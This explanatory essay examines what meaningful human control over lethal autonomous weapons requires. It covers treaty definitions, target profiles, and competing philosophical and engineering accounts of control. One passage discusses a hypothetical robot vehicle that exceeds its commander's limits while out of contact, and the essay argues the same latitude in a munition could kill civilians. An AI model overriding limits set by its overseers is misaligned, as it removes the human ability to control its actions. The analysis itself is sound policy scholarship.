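# What meaningful human control over lethal autonomous weapons requires

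## What is an autonomous weapon, and why demand human control over it?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Some are old and crude, like the land mine. Others, like the guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship, have been in service for decades. Most states say that people must keep some control over such weapons, but they disagree about what that control consists of. Much of the debate uses the term "meaningful human control", which means enough human influence over the use of force to satisfy the legal and moral reasons for wanting a person involved.

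A weapon identifies an object when its computer categorizes a sensor reading, such as an echo as a missile or a hot shape as a tank. It selects a target when it determines which of those objects to attack, and it engages the target when it fires, dives or explodes. Many ordinary weapons automate part of this process, and many more automate other tasks, such as navigation. Selection matters most in deciding whether a weapon counts as autonomous. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, calls it the "definitional core" of an autonomous weapon. An operator who sends a missile after a particular tank has made a choice that is left to sensors and software in an autonomous weapon.

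### How a target profile works

*Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper by Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36, divides weapons into two families. Howitzers and ordinary bombs apply force to a "where and when" that the user chooses. Autonomous weapons apply force to a "what". The user releases them into an area for a period of time, and they strike if and when their sensors detect something that matches a target profile, which is the set of sensor conditions that triggers an attack. Existing profiles use weight (many land mines), the shape of a heat source (some anti-tank munitions), sound (some torpedoes) and radar signature (some missile defences).

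The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition designed to destroy air-defence radars, shows the whole sequence. It is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area and crashes into whatever it attacks. The crew chooses an area where it expects to find enemy radars, programs the route and search zone, and launches the munition from a canister on a truck. The crew then has no further part in the attack. The Harpy flies to the zone and circles while its receiver picks up radio emissions and its onboard computer compares each signal with the stored characteristics of hostile radars. If nothing matches, it keeps circling and may run out of fuel without attacking anything. If a signal matches, the Harpy dives at the source and detonates.

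At launch the crew knew what kind of object the weapon would hit, but not which one, or exactly where or when. There may have been no radar switched on at the time. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* traces the legal and ethical difficulties of autonomous weapons to this one gap in the user's knowledge.

A second gap lies between the profile and the target the user has in mind. The Harpy's profile describes a radio signal and contains nothing about the building next to the antenna. Moyes gives the example of mines. An anti-personnel mine may go off under anything heavier than about 10 kg, and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than about 150 kg. The second profile is narrower, but a loaded farm cart fits it as well as a troop carrier does. A weapon that homes on the heat of vehicle engines will likewise hit civilian lorries if any are nearby. Designers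 can tighten a profile, but the weapon will then miss real targets whose signatures are slightly off. If they leave it loose, the user has to be much more careful about where the weapon goes.

### What states agreed in September 2026

Governments debate these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. They began informal talks there in 2014 and later handed the drafting to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). For most of that time they had no agreed description of the weapons. Some wanted to cover only very advanced future machines. According to Article 36, Germany once proposed covering only systems able to reason about a changing situation without pre-defined goals, which would exclude nearly every existing system. Others feared, with some reason, that a broad description would include weapons they already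 owned.

Delegates to the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent whole meetings on single words. At one session in 2025, they argued over whether "identify" belonged beside "select and engage". Reaching Critical Will's newsletter on the talks, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, ranks this among the most debated issues of that week. By December, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS had all three verbs. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, with 128 countries agreeing, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

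Paragraph 25 of that report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging ..." without intervention by a human operator of the system, resulting in loss of life. Sari quotes and analyses this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

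Just before the adoption, the group's Dutch chair put on record how delegations had understood the text. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said that the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them. Whether paragraph 25 covers a system therefore depends on what the system can do, not on its designers' purpose or its primary function. The group had considered and rejected proposals to use such criteria. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon outside paragraph 25 by declaring that it meant the autonomous mode for emergencies.

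The paragraph also makes an exception for cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". This exception was contentious in the debate of 31 August, which the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcribes. Ireland called it a loophole because the longer a weapon operates after someone has assessed the target, the less that assessment is worth. Bangladesh objected that a "specific group of targets" might leave the machine free to pick individuals from a broad category, whereas a "group of specific targets" would mean that a person had determined each one.

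The wording stayed, but the chair recorded an interpretation that largely satisfies Bangladesh. Under it, the personnel themselves must have determined the group, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a class of objects and the system selects which members to attack, the exception does not apply. The interpretation does not address elapsed time, which was Ireland's concern.

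The exception is also hard to reconcile with the capability test, which depends on what the machine can do. The exception depends on whether somebody chose the target before a particular attack, so the same munition may be covered when its crew sends it against a radar they have already located, but not when they send it to search for a target.

Sari objects mainly to the words "operating together". Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would have failed that test, because the battery can fire without it. The chair held that the new phrase means the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a candidate target, another may check it and any of several launchers may fire. These roles shift as the situation changes, so no fixed set of components makes up "the weapon".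 Since the test is capability, a radar or an analysis program might count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could supply one with data. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (from which the campaign group takes its name) requires states that are party to the protocol to review new weapons for legality, and it is unclear whether that duty now extends to such components. Sari does not think the breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether anyone intended it. The difficulty hardly arises for self-contained weapons like the Harpy.

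### Which weapons count

The other widely used definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) covers any weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, whether or not it contains artificial intelligence. The two definitions classify most weapons the same way but differ on some borderline cases.

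The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. A GGE draft of July 2024 explicitly excluded them. Article 36 pointed out that mines met the draft's description of an autonomous weapon, but accepted that other treaties already deal with them. Under the wording of paragraph 25 alone, their status depends on whether a spring that gives way under 150 kg "identifies" anything, which can be argued either way.

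Ship-defence guns are a clearer case. Radar finds the incoming missile, a computer classifies it as a threat, and the gun fires within seconds. Many of these guns can also engage aircraft and boats, and on the chair's reading that capability is enough to bring them under the paragraph about loss of life, even though shooting down a missile usually kills nobody. A radar-seeking munition like the Harpy is also covered, at least when its crew sends it to search.

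With automatic terminal guidance, a drone pilot watches a video feed and marks a vehicle. The drone's software then tracks the vehicle and steers the last stretch, even if the radio link drops. Locking on to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous in the ICRC's sense, because a person selected the target, and paragraph 25's exception supports the same conclusion. The classification changes if the software can look for a similar vehicle after losing the first, though the two kinds of drone may look the same from outside.

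Both definitions exclude decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. The ICRC sets them aside, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed that an earlier GGE draft also excluded them, while noting that Israel has reportedly used such software for targeting in Gaza. The boundary is not clear-cut, because someone who approves every recommendation in a few seconds may contribute little more than the crew of a Harpy, and arguably less. The July 2024 draft included weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation" in an attempt to cover a related case.

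Another way to sort weapons is by a person's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one approves or supervises the attacks. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch, made these terms common. They only partly match the definitions above, under which a supervised weapon is still autonomous. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a supervisor who can intervene, and most operate where there are no civilians. The terms also do not indicate how much the person understands or how long they have to react.

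### Three duties that bind the attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, predates autonomous weapons but applies to them as it does to all others. Three of its duties come up constantly. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, never civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as checking the target, choosing a less destructive weapon, or calling off the attack if the target turns out not to be what it seemed.

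All three require judgement about particular circumstances, and on the ICRC's reading, people must make that judgement and cannot delegate it to a machine. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which strike will happen, so must assess every possible strike beforehand. A Harpy's crew would need to be satisfied that any emitter matching the profile, anywhere in the search zone and at any time while the munition can fly, would be a lawful target, and that destroying it would not kill too many people nearby.

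That is manageable for an air-defence radar in an empty desert, since a radar is a military object by its nature. A school becomes one only while soldiers are using it, and heat and radar signatures don't show that use. People are harder still, because a soldier who surrenders or collapses wounded is no longer a lawful target, and this can happen in the seconds before a strike.

### Where the demand for control came from

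Two documents published in November 2012 have shaped the dispute ever since. *Losing Humanity* argued that fully autonomous weapons would be unable to meet these legal standards and called for a ban before anyone built them. Two days later, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, which required such weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

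Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The phrase turned a prohibition into a positive requirement, which governments could accept without first agreeing on what to ban. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Roff and Moyes, derives the concept from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without really understanding the situation, does not exercise control in a substantive sense.

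Article 36 wanted the control to cover "individual attacks", so general oversight of a campaign would not be enough. Beyond that, Roff and Moyes acknowledged that "meaningful" was mostly a placeholder for something states had yet to define together, including how far away the person may be in distance or time. The lack of a definition helped the phrase spread and let so many governments endorse it while meaning different things.

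The American wording refers to "appropriate" human "judgment" instead of "control". "Control" suggests a hold on the attack itself, while a commander can exercise "judgment" entirely before launch and then lose contact with the weapon. "Appropriate" also sets no minimum. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the GGE, says the central issue is that people who employ these weapons can rely on them to select and engage targets. It adds that machines are not moral agents who come between a person and the consequences, so the people who use them remain responsible.

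UN drafts from 2024 onwards tried to reconcile the two with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", under which the required degree of control varies with the situation. Not everyone welcomed this wording. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists an event held alongside the September 2026 session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

Four concerns lie behind the demand for human control, whichever phrase people use for it. The first is whether attacks will comply with the legal rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. The second is responsibility, since someone should have to answer for it if the weapon kills the wrong people. Third, many critics hold that letting a machine choose a human being to kill is an affront to that person's dignity, even if the killing is lawful. The fourth is that a ruler could abuse armed force that no longer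 depends on large numbers of soldiers willing to use it.

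## What makes human control meaningful?

Almost everyone who has tried to define meaningful human control agrees that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. They disagree about what that person must know, when the decision must be made, and whether anyone must be able to reverse it.

Suppose an army has located three truck-mounted air-defence radars in farmland beside a town. A crew launches a loitering munition like the Harpy to attack them. The search zone covers the fields and the town's nearest streets. The munition can circle for nine hours and has no radio link for calling it off. Four hours after launch, one truck drives into the town, parks beside a school and switches on its radar. The signal matches the stored profile, so the munition dives at the radar.

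### What the user must know

Roff and Moyes list what strengthens human control over any technology. The technology should be predictable, reliable, and transparent enough for its user to find out why it acted. The user needs accurate information about the intended outcome, how the weapon works, and the place where it will operate. A person must start the process while that information is still accurate, there must be some possibility of timely intervention afterwards, and identifiable people must answer for the result.

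Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places the duty to take precautions on those who "plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that people must exercise judgement over each attack, at the tactical level, and that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a fresh human order. Otherwise, they fear, the meaning of "attack" will broaden until a single decision covers many strikes over a wide area, and the commander will know too little about any of them. They acknowledge that the law does not settle how far apart in space or time the targets of one attack may be, which weakens their argument.

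On this account, the radar hunt looks badly controlled. The crew understood the munition and it worked as designed, but their information about the area was at least four hours old when it dived, and nobody could act on anything newer. However, for systems that work faster than people can, Roff and Moyes allow another system or process to intervene, so a timer that ditched the munition after half an hour might count as intervention.

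Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, drew partly on the weapons that armed forces already use. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range has seconds to decide, relies entirely on sensors and processors, and leaves computers to guide the missile. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control, and they think any usable account has to accommodate it. They arrive at three components:

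- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have had proper training.

None of the three components explicitly requires that the crew be able to call the weapon back, so the radar hunt could satisfy them all. Whether it does depends mostly on the second component. If the crew had good grounds to think the trucks would stay in the fields, the strike beside the school was an accident in a controlled attack. If the crew knew that such trucks often hide in towns, it lacked control from launch.

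A drawback of starting from present practice is that it tends to become the standard. In a statement to UN delegates, CNAS (2015), the think tank that published the paper, said that the components help explain how people control weapons that are not autonomous, but leave open whether states need the concept of meaningful human control or should adopt it.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers at Delft University of Technology, present the most developed theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They borrow it from the debate about free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if all those actions have causes, provided they have the right kind of control over them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza called one such kind "guidance control" and gave it two conditions.

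The first condition is that the process leading to an action must respond to reasons. In a sufficiently broad range of circumstances, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and change the action. Someone with agoraphobia who knows they ought to go out and help an injured stranger, but cannot leave the house, fails this condition. The second is that the process must be the agent's own, meaning the agent accepts being answerable for its effects. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is answerable for the result because they chose to rely on the coin. A brainwashed person responds to reasons but fails the second condition, because those reasons are someone else's.

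Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act. They adapt Fischer and Ravizza's first condition into **tracking**, which requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the human moral reasons and the facts that are relevant in the circumstances. They make "respond" precise using Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which requires a belief to vary with the truth. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target, and let M be the method the attacker uses to find out.

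- If P were true, M would indicate that children are present.
- If P were false, M would not indicate it.

These conditionals cover situations that never occurred, so a good record is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking also requires the weapon to respond correctly to the facts it detects. If the presence of children is a reason for the commander to hold fire, their presence must cause the weapon to hold fire. No machine does this perfectly, and the theory does not specify how reliable a weapon must be.

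The second condition is **tracing**. Philosophers use the word for cases like that of a drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Many people design and use a weapon system, and at least one of them must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold them to account for those effects.

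Tracing requires the same person to understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits well but assume that commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails in this case even though nobody has acted in bad faith.

The tracking and tracing conditions explain why having a person press a button is not enough for meaningful control. If the person presses it whenever a light comes on, the attack depends on the light. The light would still come on if children were at the target, and the person would still press the button, so the system does not track the reason to stop. Pressing the button also doesn't show that the person understands the machine behind the light. If someone earlier in the process understands it and accepts responsibility,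 that person satisfies the tracing condition, and would do so even without the button.

The radar-hunting munition fails the tracking condition. It would have dived with or without the school, since its receiver registers only radio signals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that designers can also arrange the surroundings so that a machine never meets situations it cannot handle, as when separate lanes keep self-driving cars away from cyclists. A search zone from which no truck could reach a town would do the same for the munition, without a better sensor. The tracing condition depends on whether anyone in the crew, or behind it, understood that the profile contains nothing about an emitter's surroundings and expected to answer for the consequences.

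Oddly, the same dive beside the school is under meaningful human control if the commander is callous but not if the commander is careful. Suppose a callous commander knows that the trucks hide beside the school and that the munition cannot allow for this, but launches anyway because destroying the radars matters more to them. The munition then acts in line with the commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that in deliberate unlawful attacks generally, both conditions hold, the commander is culpable, and the weapon is under meaningful human control.

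That makes sense if the purpose of control is to ensure that somebody is rightly responsible, but it doesn't help if the purpose is to protect the school. The result also depends on which reasons count as "relevant" in the tracking condition. If the reasons behind the law of war always count, the callous commander's munition also fails the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave this open, since people can agree on the definition and still disagree about which reasons, and whose, a weapon should follow.

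### Four properties for engineers

Tracking and tracing don't specify what an engineer should build. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, a Delft group that included van den Hoven, proposed four design properties to address this in *Meaningful human control* (2021). They developed the properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with automated cars and software that screens job applicants, so applying them to weapons goes beyond the paper's examples.

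The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a boundary for where a system *ought* to operate. The munition can search for targets in the town's streets, but a moral domain would exclude those streets. Second, people and machines need compatible representations of the situation. The crew's map shows a school, but nothing in the munition's stored profile corresponds to one.

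The third property is that a person's responsibility should be in proportion to their ability and authority to control the system. This counts against blaming the crew for what happened in the fourth hour, when it could do nothing, and points instead to whoever chose a nine-hour weapon without a link. The fourth is that the machine's actions should be explicitly connected to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. For the munition, that might mean a record tying the dive to a launch order from someone who knew what the profile would match. The properties don't set a threshold for meaningful control, but they are more useful to a designer than the conditions alone because each can fail separately and each failure suggests a different repair.

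### Different requirements for different weapons

In their 2021 article *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini think it is a mistake to look for a single formula for meaningful human control. The Dutch government had proposed that the control commanders exercise when planning an attack is sufficient. They consider this far too permissive for a weapon that searches for hours while the situation below it changes. They consider a ban on all autonomy too strict, because it would outlaw defenses against incoming rockets, such as Israel's Iron Dome, whose autonomy nobody has challenged in international forums.

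One proposal derives three roles for a person from the reasons for wanting one involved. As a *fail-safe actor*, the person prevents malfunctions and machine errors from harming civilians. Researchers have tricked image classifiers into labeling a turtle as a rifle and a school bus as an ostrich, mistakes that a human observer would catch at once. Machines might come to make fewer errors than soldiers overall and still make some that soldiers would not. As an *accountability attractor*, the person has enough control over the weapon for a court to hold them criminally responsible if it is used in a way that would be a war crime had a soldier done the same. As a *moral agency enactor*, the person ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

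How much control these roles require depends on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Amoroso and Tamburrini express this in "if-then" rules that assign each use of a weapon to one of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

- **L1:** A person selects the target and starts the attack.
- **L2:** A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
- **L3:** A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
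- **L4:** A program selects and attacks while a person supervises and can stop it.
- **L5:** A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation.

The default is L1 or L2, and any level with less human control requires an exception that states have agreed on. L4 is acceptable only for weapons that defend against objects such as incoming shells. L3 can suffice when planners have already chosen the target and an operator only needs to confirm that nothing has changed. Loitering, machine learning and swarming make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict, so weapons with these features require more human control. L5 is ruled out unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the operator in effect chooses the target.

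The radar hunt is unacceptable under these rules because it is an L5 attack by a loitering weapon near civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss almost the same case. They note that a newer Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours, during which an enemy may drive a radar from an empty area to one near a school or hospital.

They explain the failure with a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. A commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not occur without that order. If the weapon is dependable, the launch order may give the crew control over whether a radar is destroyed, but not over whether a radar is destroyed *and no child dies*, because in some relevantly similar situations the truck is beside the school.

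The British air force once reached a similar conclusion, which suggests that the default is practical. An early version of its Brimstone missile had to search for targets by itself within a designated box. That was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the air force urgently ordered a modification that let a person pick the target with a laser.

The accounts divide differently if the mission changes slightly. If the munition had a camera and a radio link, and a person had to approve every dive, Roff and Moyes could now be satisfied, and so could Horowitz and Scharre, as long as the person saw enough and had time to think. Tracking would improve too, because the person could respond to the school. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still object, because approving one target that a machine has selected is L3, and they require L2 for a loitering weapon looking for targets of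 opportunity unless states have agreed otherwise.

Now suppose the munition has no link to its operator and flies over an empty desert for twenty minutes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could accept this because the desert contains almost nothing that the munition should respond to but can't, and Horowitz and Scharre could accept it too. Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally want a person to approve the dive onto the trucks even there, because the crews may be wounded or trying to surrender. The three accounts differ on whether a person can finish exercising control before launch.

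### Is the concept too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" that only seems to resolve anything. In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), Amoroso and Tamburrini found that states still agreed on little beyond the need for human responsibility. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025), Calvert complains that engineers still lack explicit guidance and that the many attempts to provide it have diverged.

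Roff and Moyes reply that the elements of control are useful even before states have agreed how much control is enough. A less transparent weapon that searches a wider area for longer gives its user less control, wherever the threshold is set. The law of war also uses terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" that have no numerical definition.

The accounts of meaningful human control are less vague than the diplomatic phrase itself. Applied to the munition, they lead to fairly definite but conflicting conclusions. Governments can therefore choose among competing definitions.

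One of those choices is whether human control is a way of making sure that people can comply with existing law or an additional rule. Horowitz and Scharre describe a school of thought for each view. According to the second, a weapon that complied with every other rule would still be unlawful without human control. They report three objections that this school raises to such a weapon: nobody might be accountable when it failed, people ought to make moral judgements themselves even where a machine could get them right, and an autonomous weapon that went wrong could attack many wrong targets before anyone stopped it. The third objection seems the hardest to dismiss, because it needs no special theory of responsibility and applies to a weapon that is lawful as long as it works.

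### Could a weapon satisfy tracking with nobody there?

A much better munition could detect the school, estimate the danger to the children and hold off whenever a conscientious commander would. It would seem to meet the tracking condition with nobody watching, but it sounds wrong to call that human control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition for meaningful human control requires a person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. That person can be anyone in the weapon's "design history or use context", so it could be an engineer who finished work years before the attack. They accept that highly autonomous weapons might therefore one day remain under meaningful human control, given enough technical and institutional progress. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Asaro reject this and insist that an operator decide on each attack close to the time it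 happens.

Mark Roorda has suggested that an autonomous weapon is under sufficient control if commanders follow NATO's existing targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven object that a procedure can assign a duty to someone who is unable to carry it out. A general could, for example, sign the form approving a launch without being able to make the assessments it calls for. Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, has listed what a general would need to assess before launching such a weapon, including whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether the staff could shut it down at once.

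The objection succeeds against tracking on its own. It shows only that the two conditions together guarantee a responsible person who may be far from the attack. Anyone who also wants a person to decide at the time of the attack needs a further premise, such as Roff and Moyes's reading of the law on attacks or Amoroso and Tamburrini's demand for a moral agent.

### Command instead of control

Some military researchers would drop the word "control". Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that the word presupposes simple machines and a commander who micromanages them. They add that an enemy will try to jam the link the commander uses to intervene, and that waiting for a person wastes the speed that made the machine worth having.

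One proposal is to treat the machine as a subordinate under "mission command", a doctrine of Prussian origin that most Western armed forces say they follow. The commander states the purpose of an operation, the desired end state and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. Subordinates are expected to show "disciplined initiative", which means acting on their own judgement within the commander's intent.

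Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks a partly concealed route from the three the vehicle offers, and tells it to report, with a recommendation, if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle decides on its own to slow down because of dust, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it fails to get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves after learning of the detour.

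Most people would probably want the vehicle to exceed its limit to save a wounded soldier. But if the munition could also exceed its limits to carry out the commander's plain wish to destroy the radars, it would follow the truck out of the search zone and into the town while the link was down. That attack may kill the people whom the limit protected, whereas the rescue takes a few minutes and adds some risk of detection.

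Mission command between people also rests on mutual trust, and Hepworth and colleagues concede that this does not carry over to machines. Testing and experience can give a commander confidence in a machine, but the machine cannot trust the commander in return. They would hold the military unit as a whole accountable, and they reject the idea of an accountability gap because a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment. Even with such a chain, tracing can fail if nobody in it both understood the weapon and expected to answer for it.

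The disagreement is partly about definitions. Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven never required. A commander who sets well-tested bounds for a machine, and knows how it will behave within them, may well satisfy their tracking and tracing conditions. If so, command is one way of exercising control. Hepworth and colleagues are right that much of a commander's work comes before the action, but they don't specify the minimum a commander must settle before delegating.

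### Can control be a number?

If control comes in degrees, it may be possible to measure it. Calvert describes an earlier model for automated driving that identifies the people who could influence a car, assesses how much meaningful control each can exert, and scores the tracing condition.

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, go further and add a pass mark. They rate a cyber weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state deploying it understands the system (U), can predict its targets (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit what it did (A). The total is a weighted sum:

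$$0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A$$

The pass mark is

$$0.70\,\pi + 0.30\,(1 - 1/R)$$

where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. With R set at 15, the pass mark is 0.875 when π is 0.85 and 0.98 when the target is certainly civilian. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven real operations attributed to states, among them Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. They came out between 0.19 and 0.66. The only system to pass was a hypothetical defensive one, with 0.91.

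A sum lets strength in one component make up for weakness in another. Nayak and colleagues give the example of a system with full marks everywhere except a mediocre 0.60 for override, which totals 0.88 and passes. Even a weapon that nobody could stop, with full marks for the rest, would total 0.70 and pass whenever π is below 0.6. Nayak and colleagues therefore require a separate check on each component, after which the total adds little.

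The pass mark is hard to justify. The formula sets the required override score at 1 − 1/R, but the acceptable ratio of advantage to harm has no connection to how easily an operator can abort. It also gives a pass mark for targets that are certainly civilian, which the law forbids attacking no matter how good the operator's control is.

Nayak and colleagues say that their weights are illustrative. To test whether other raters would agree with their scores, they had a large language model rate the same cases in three separate runs. The scores were similar across runs, and all eleven real operations failed again, by a wider margin. But the hypothetical system, the only case that had passed, now scored 0.80 to 0.82 and failed. The scheme can identify operations with very poor control, but near the pass mark, where a regulator would need it most, the result depends on who does the scoring.

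A profile with a minimum for each component would avoid the trade-offs and still let a reviewer compare weapons. States would then have to agree on the minimums, which would reopen the earlier disagreement. Horowitz and Scharre set no explicit minimum for the ability to call off an attack once it has begun. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require a person to choose the target, except when the weapon defends against incoming objects, in which case the power to stop it would be enough.

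## Can limits set before an attack replace a decision during it?

One view of human control requires a person to judge each attack. Another allows a commander to exercise judgment beforehand, by choosing the weapon and limiting where, when and against what it may act. The difference matters most for weapons like the radar-hunting munition, which a crew can restrict before launch but cannot contact afterwards.

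Article 36's original 2013 proposal required operators to know why any specific object had come up as a target and to start the attack with a "positive action", according to the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*. A stricter rule would require a person to reason about every use of force. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) note that this would rule out nearly all autonomous weapons, except perhaps those that attack uninhabited military objects such as missiles and drones.

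At a workshop held for the study, some experts disagreed. They thought that the more sophisticated a weapon becomes, the less its user needs to control it during an attack, provided the user chose it properly and took feasible precautions. Others replied that the law requires human judgement however good the machine is.

Part of the dispute is about when an attack begins. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins when the weapon is activated, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, even if the sensors haven't found it yet. The ICRC agrees, and treats each engagement as a separate attack. If so, the crew of the radar-hunting munition is right to make its legal judgement at launch. But the attack then lasts as long as the munition is searching, up to nine hours, and so does the duty to call it off if the target turns out to be unlawful.

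### Who decides what in an air strike

In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 post on an ICRC blog, Merel Ekelhof questions whether ordinary weapons involve the kind of decision critics want to preserve. Drawing on conversations with more than 50 practitioners, she describes an F-16 pilot sent to drop satellite-guided bombs on a military compound on a rainy, overcast night.

Most of the decisions come before take-off. Planners formulate the objectives of the campaign and develop targets that serve them, at first without considering which weapon to use. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander check the compound and approve it as a target. The staff also estimate the harm to civilians, weigh it against the military advantage, choose the bombs and the aim point, and set any restrictions on the strike. The pilot receives a package with the results and a weather forecast, and then goes through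 six steps:

1. **Find.** The pilot flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. Since the coordinates are already in the system, this is a navigation task.
2. **Fix.** The pilot would normally identify the target, but cannot see it through the cloud and relies on the aircraft's systems and the earlier approval.
3. **Track.** The compound does not move, so there is little to do.
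4. **Target.** Headquarters has already dealt with the legal questions. Because the risk to civilians is low, tactical command may let the pilot strike without asking again.
5. **Engage.** A computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses the switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates.
6. **Assess.** The pilot reports what little is visible, and others gather further information about the damage.

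The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or carries out a legal analysis. Pressing the switch could be called an informed decision, since the pilot expects a particular effect on a known target, or the kind of button-pressing that Article 36 rejected. Ekelhof thinks it is more useful to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls its critical decisions, which she calls "distributed control". The division of labour varies, and in an unplanned strike a pilot may receive instructions in flight without even learning the type of target.

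This is a good argument against requiring the person who releases a weapon to have judged the target personally, but it does less to justify a weapon that searches for its target. In the radar hunt, nobody at headquarters or in the launch crew chose the truck beside the school, whereas somebody chose the compound and the bombs were aimed only at it. Boulanin and colleagues accept that many people share control, but insist that being involved earlier cannot substitute for control at the point of use.

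But the air strike can also rest on outdated information. If a family took shelter in the compound after the commander approved the strike, the pilot would not see them. Armed forces already accept some risk that an earlier judgement has gone out of date. A weapon that searches for targets increases that risk because the judgement has to cover many possible targets and often several hours.

### Which limits can a commander set?

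The experts at the workshop disagreed about whether technology could replace human judgement, but they agreed on three kinds of practical control. A user can restrict the weapon itself, including its targets, its area and time of operation, and the size of its effects. A user can also control the surroundings, for example by closing airspace or putting up fences and warnings. Finally, people can supervise the weapon and stop it.

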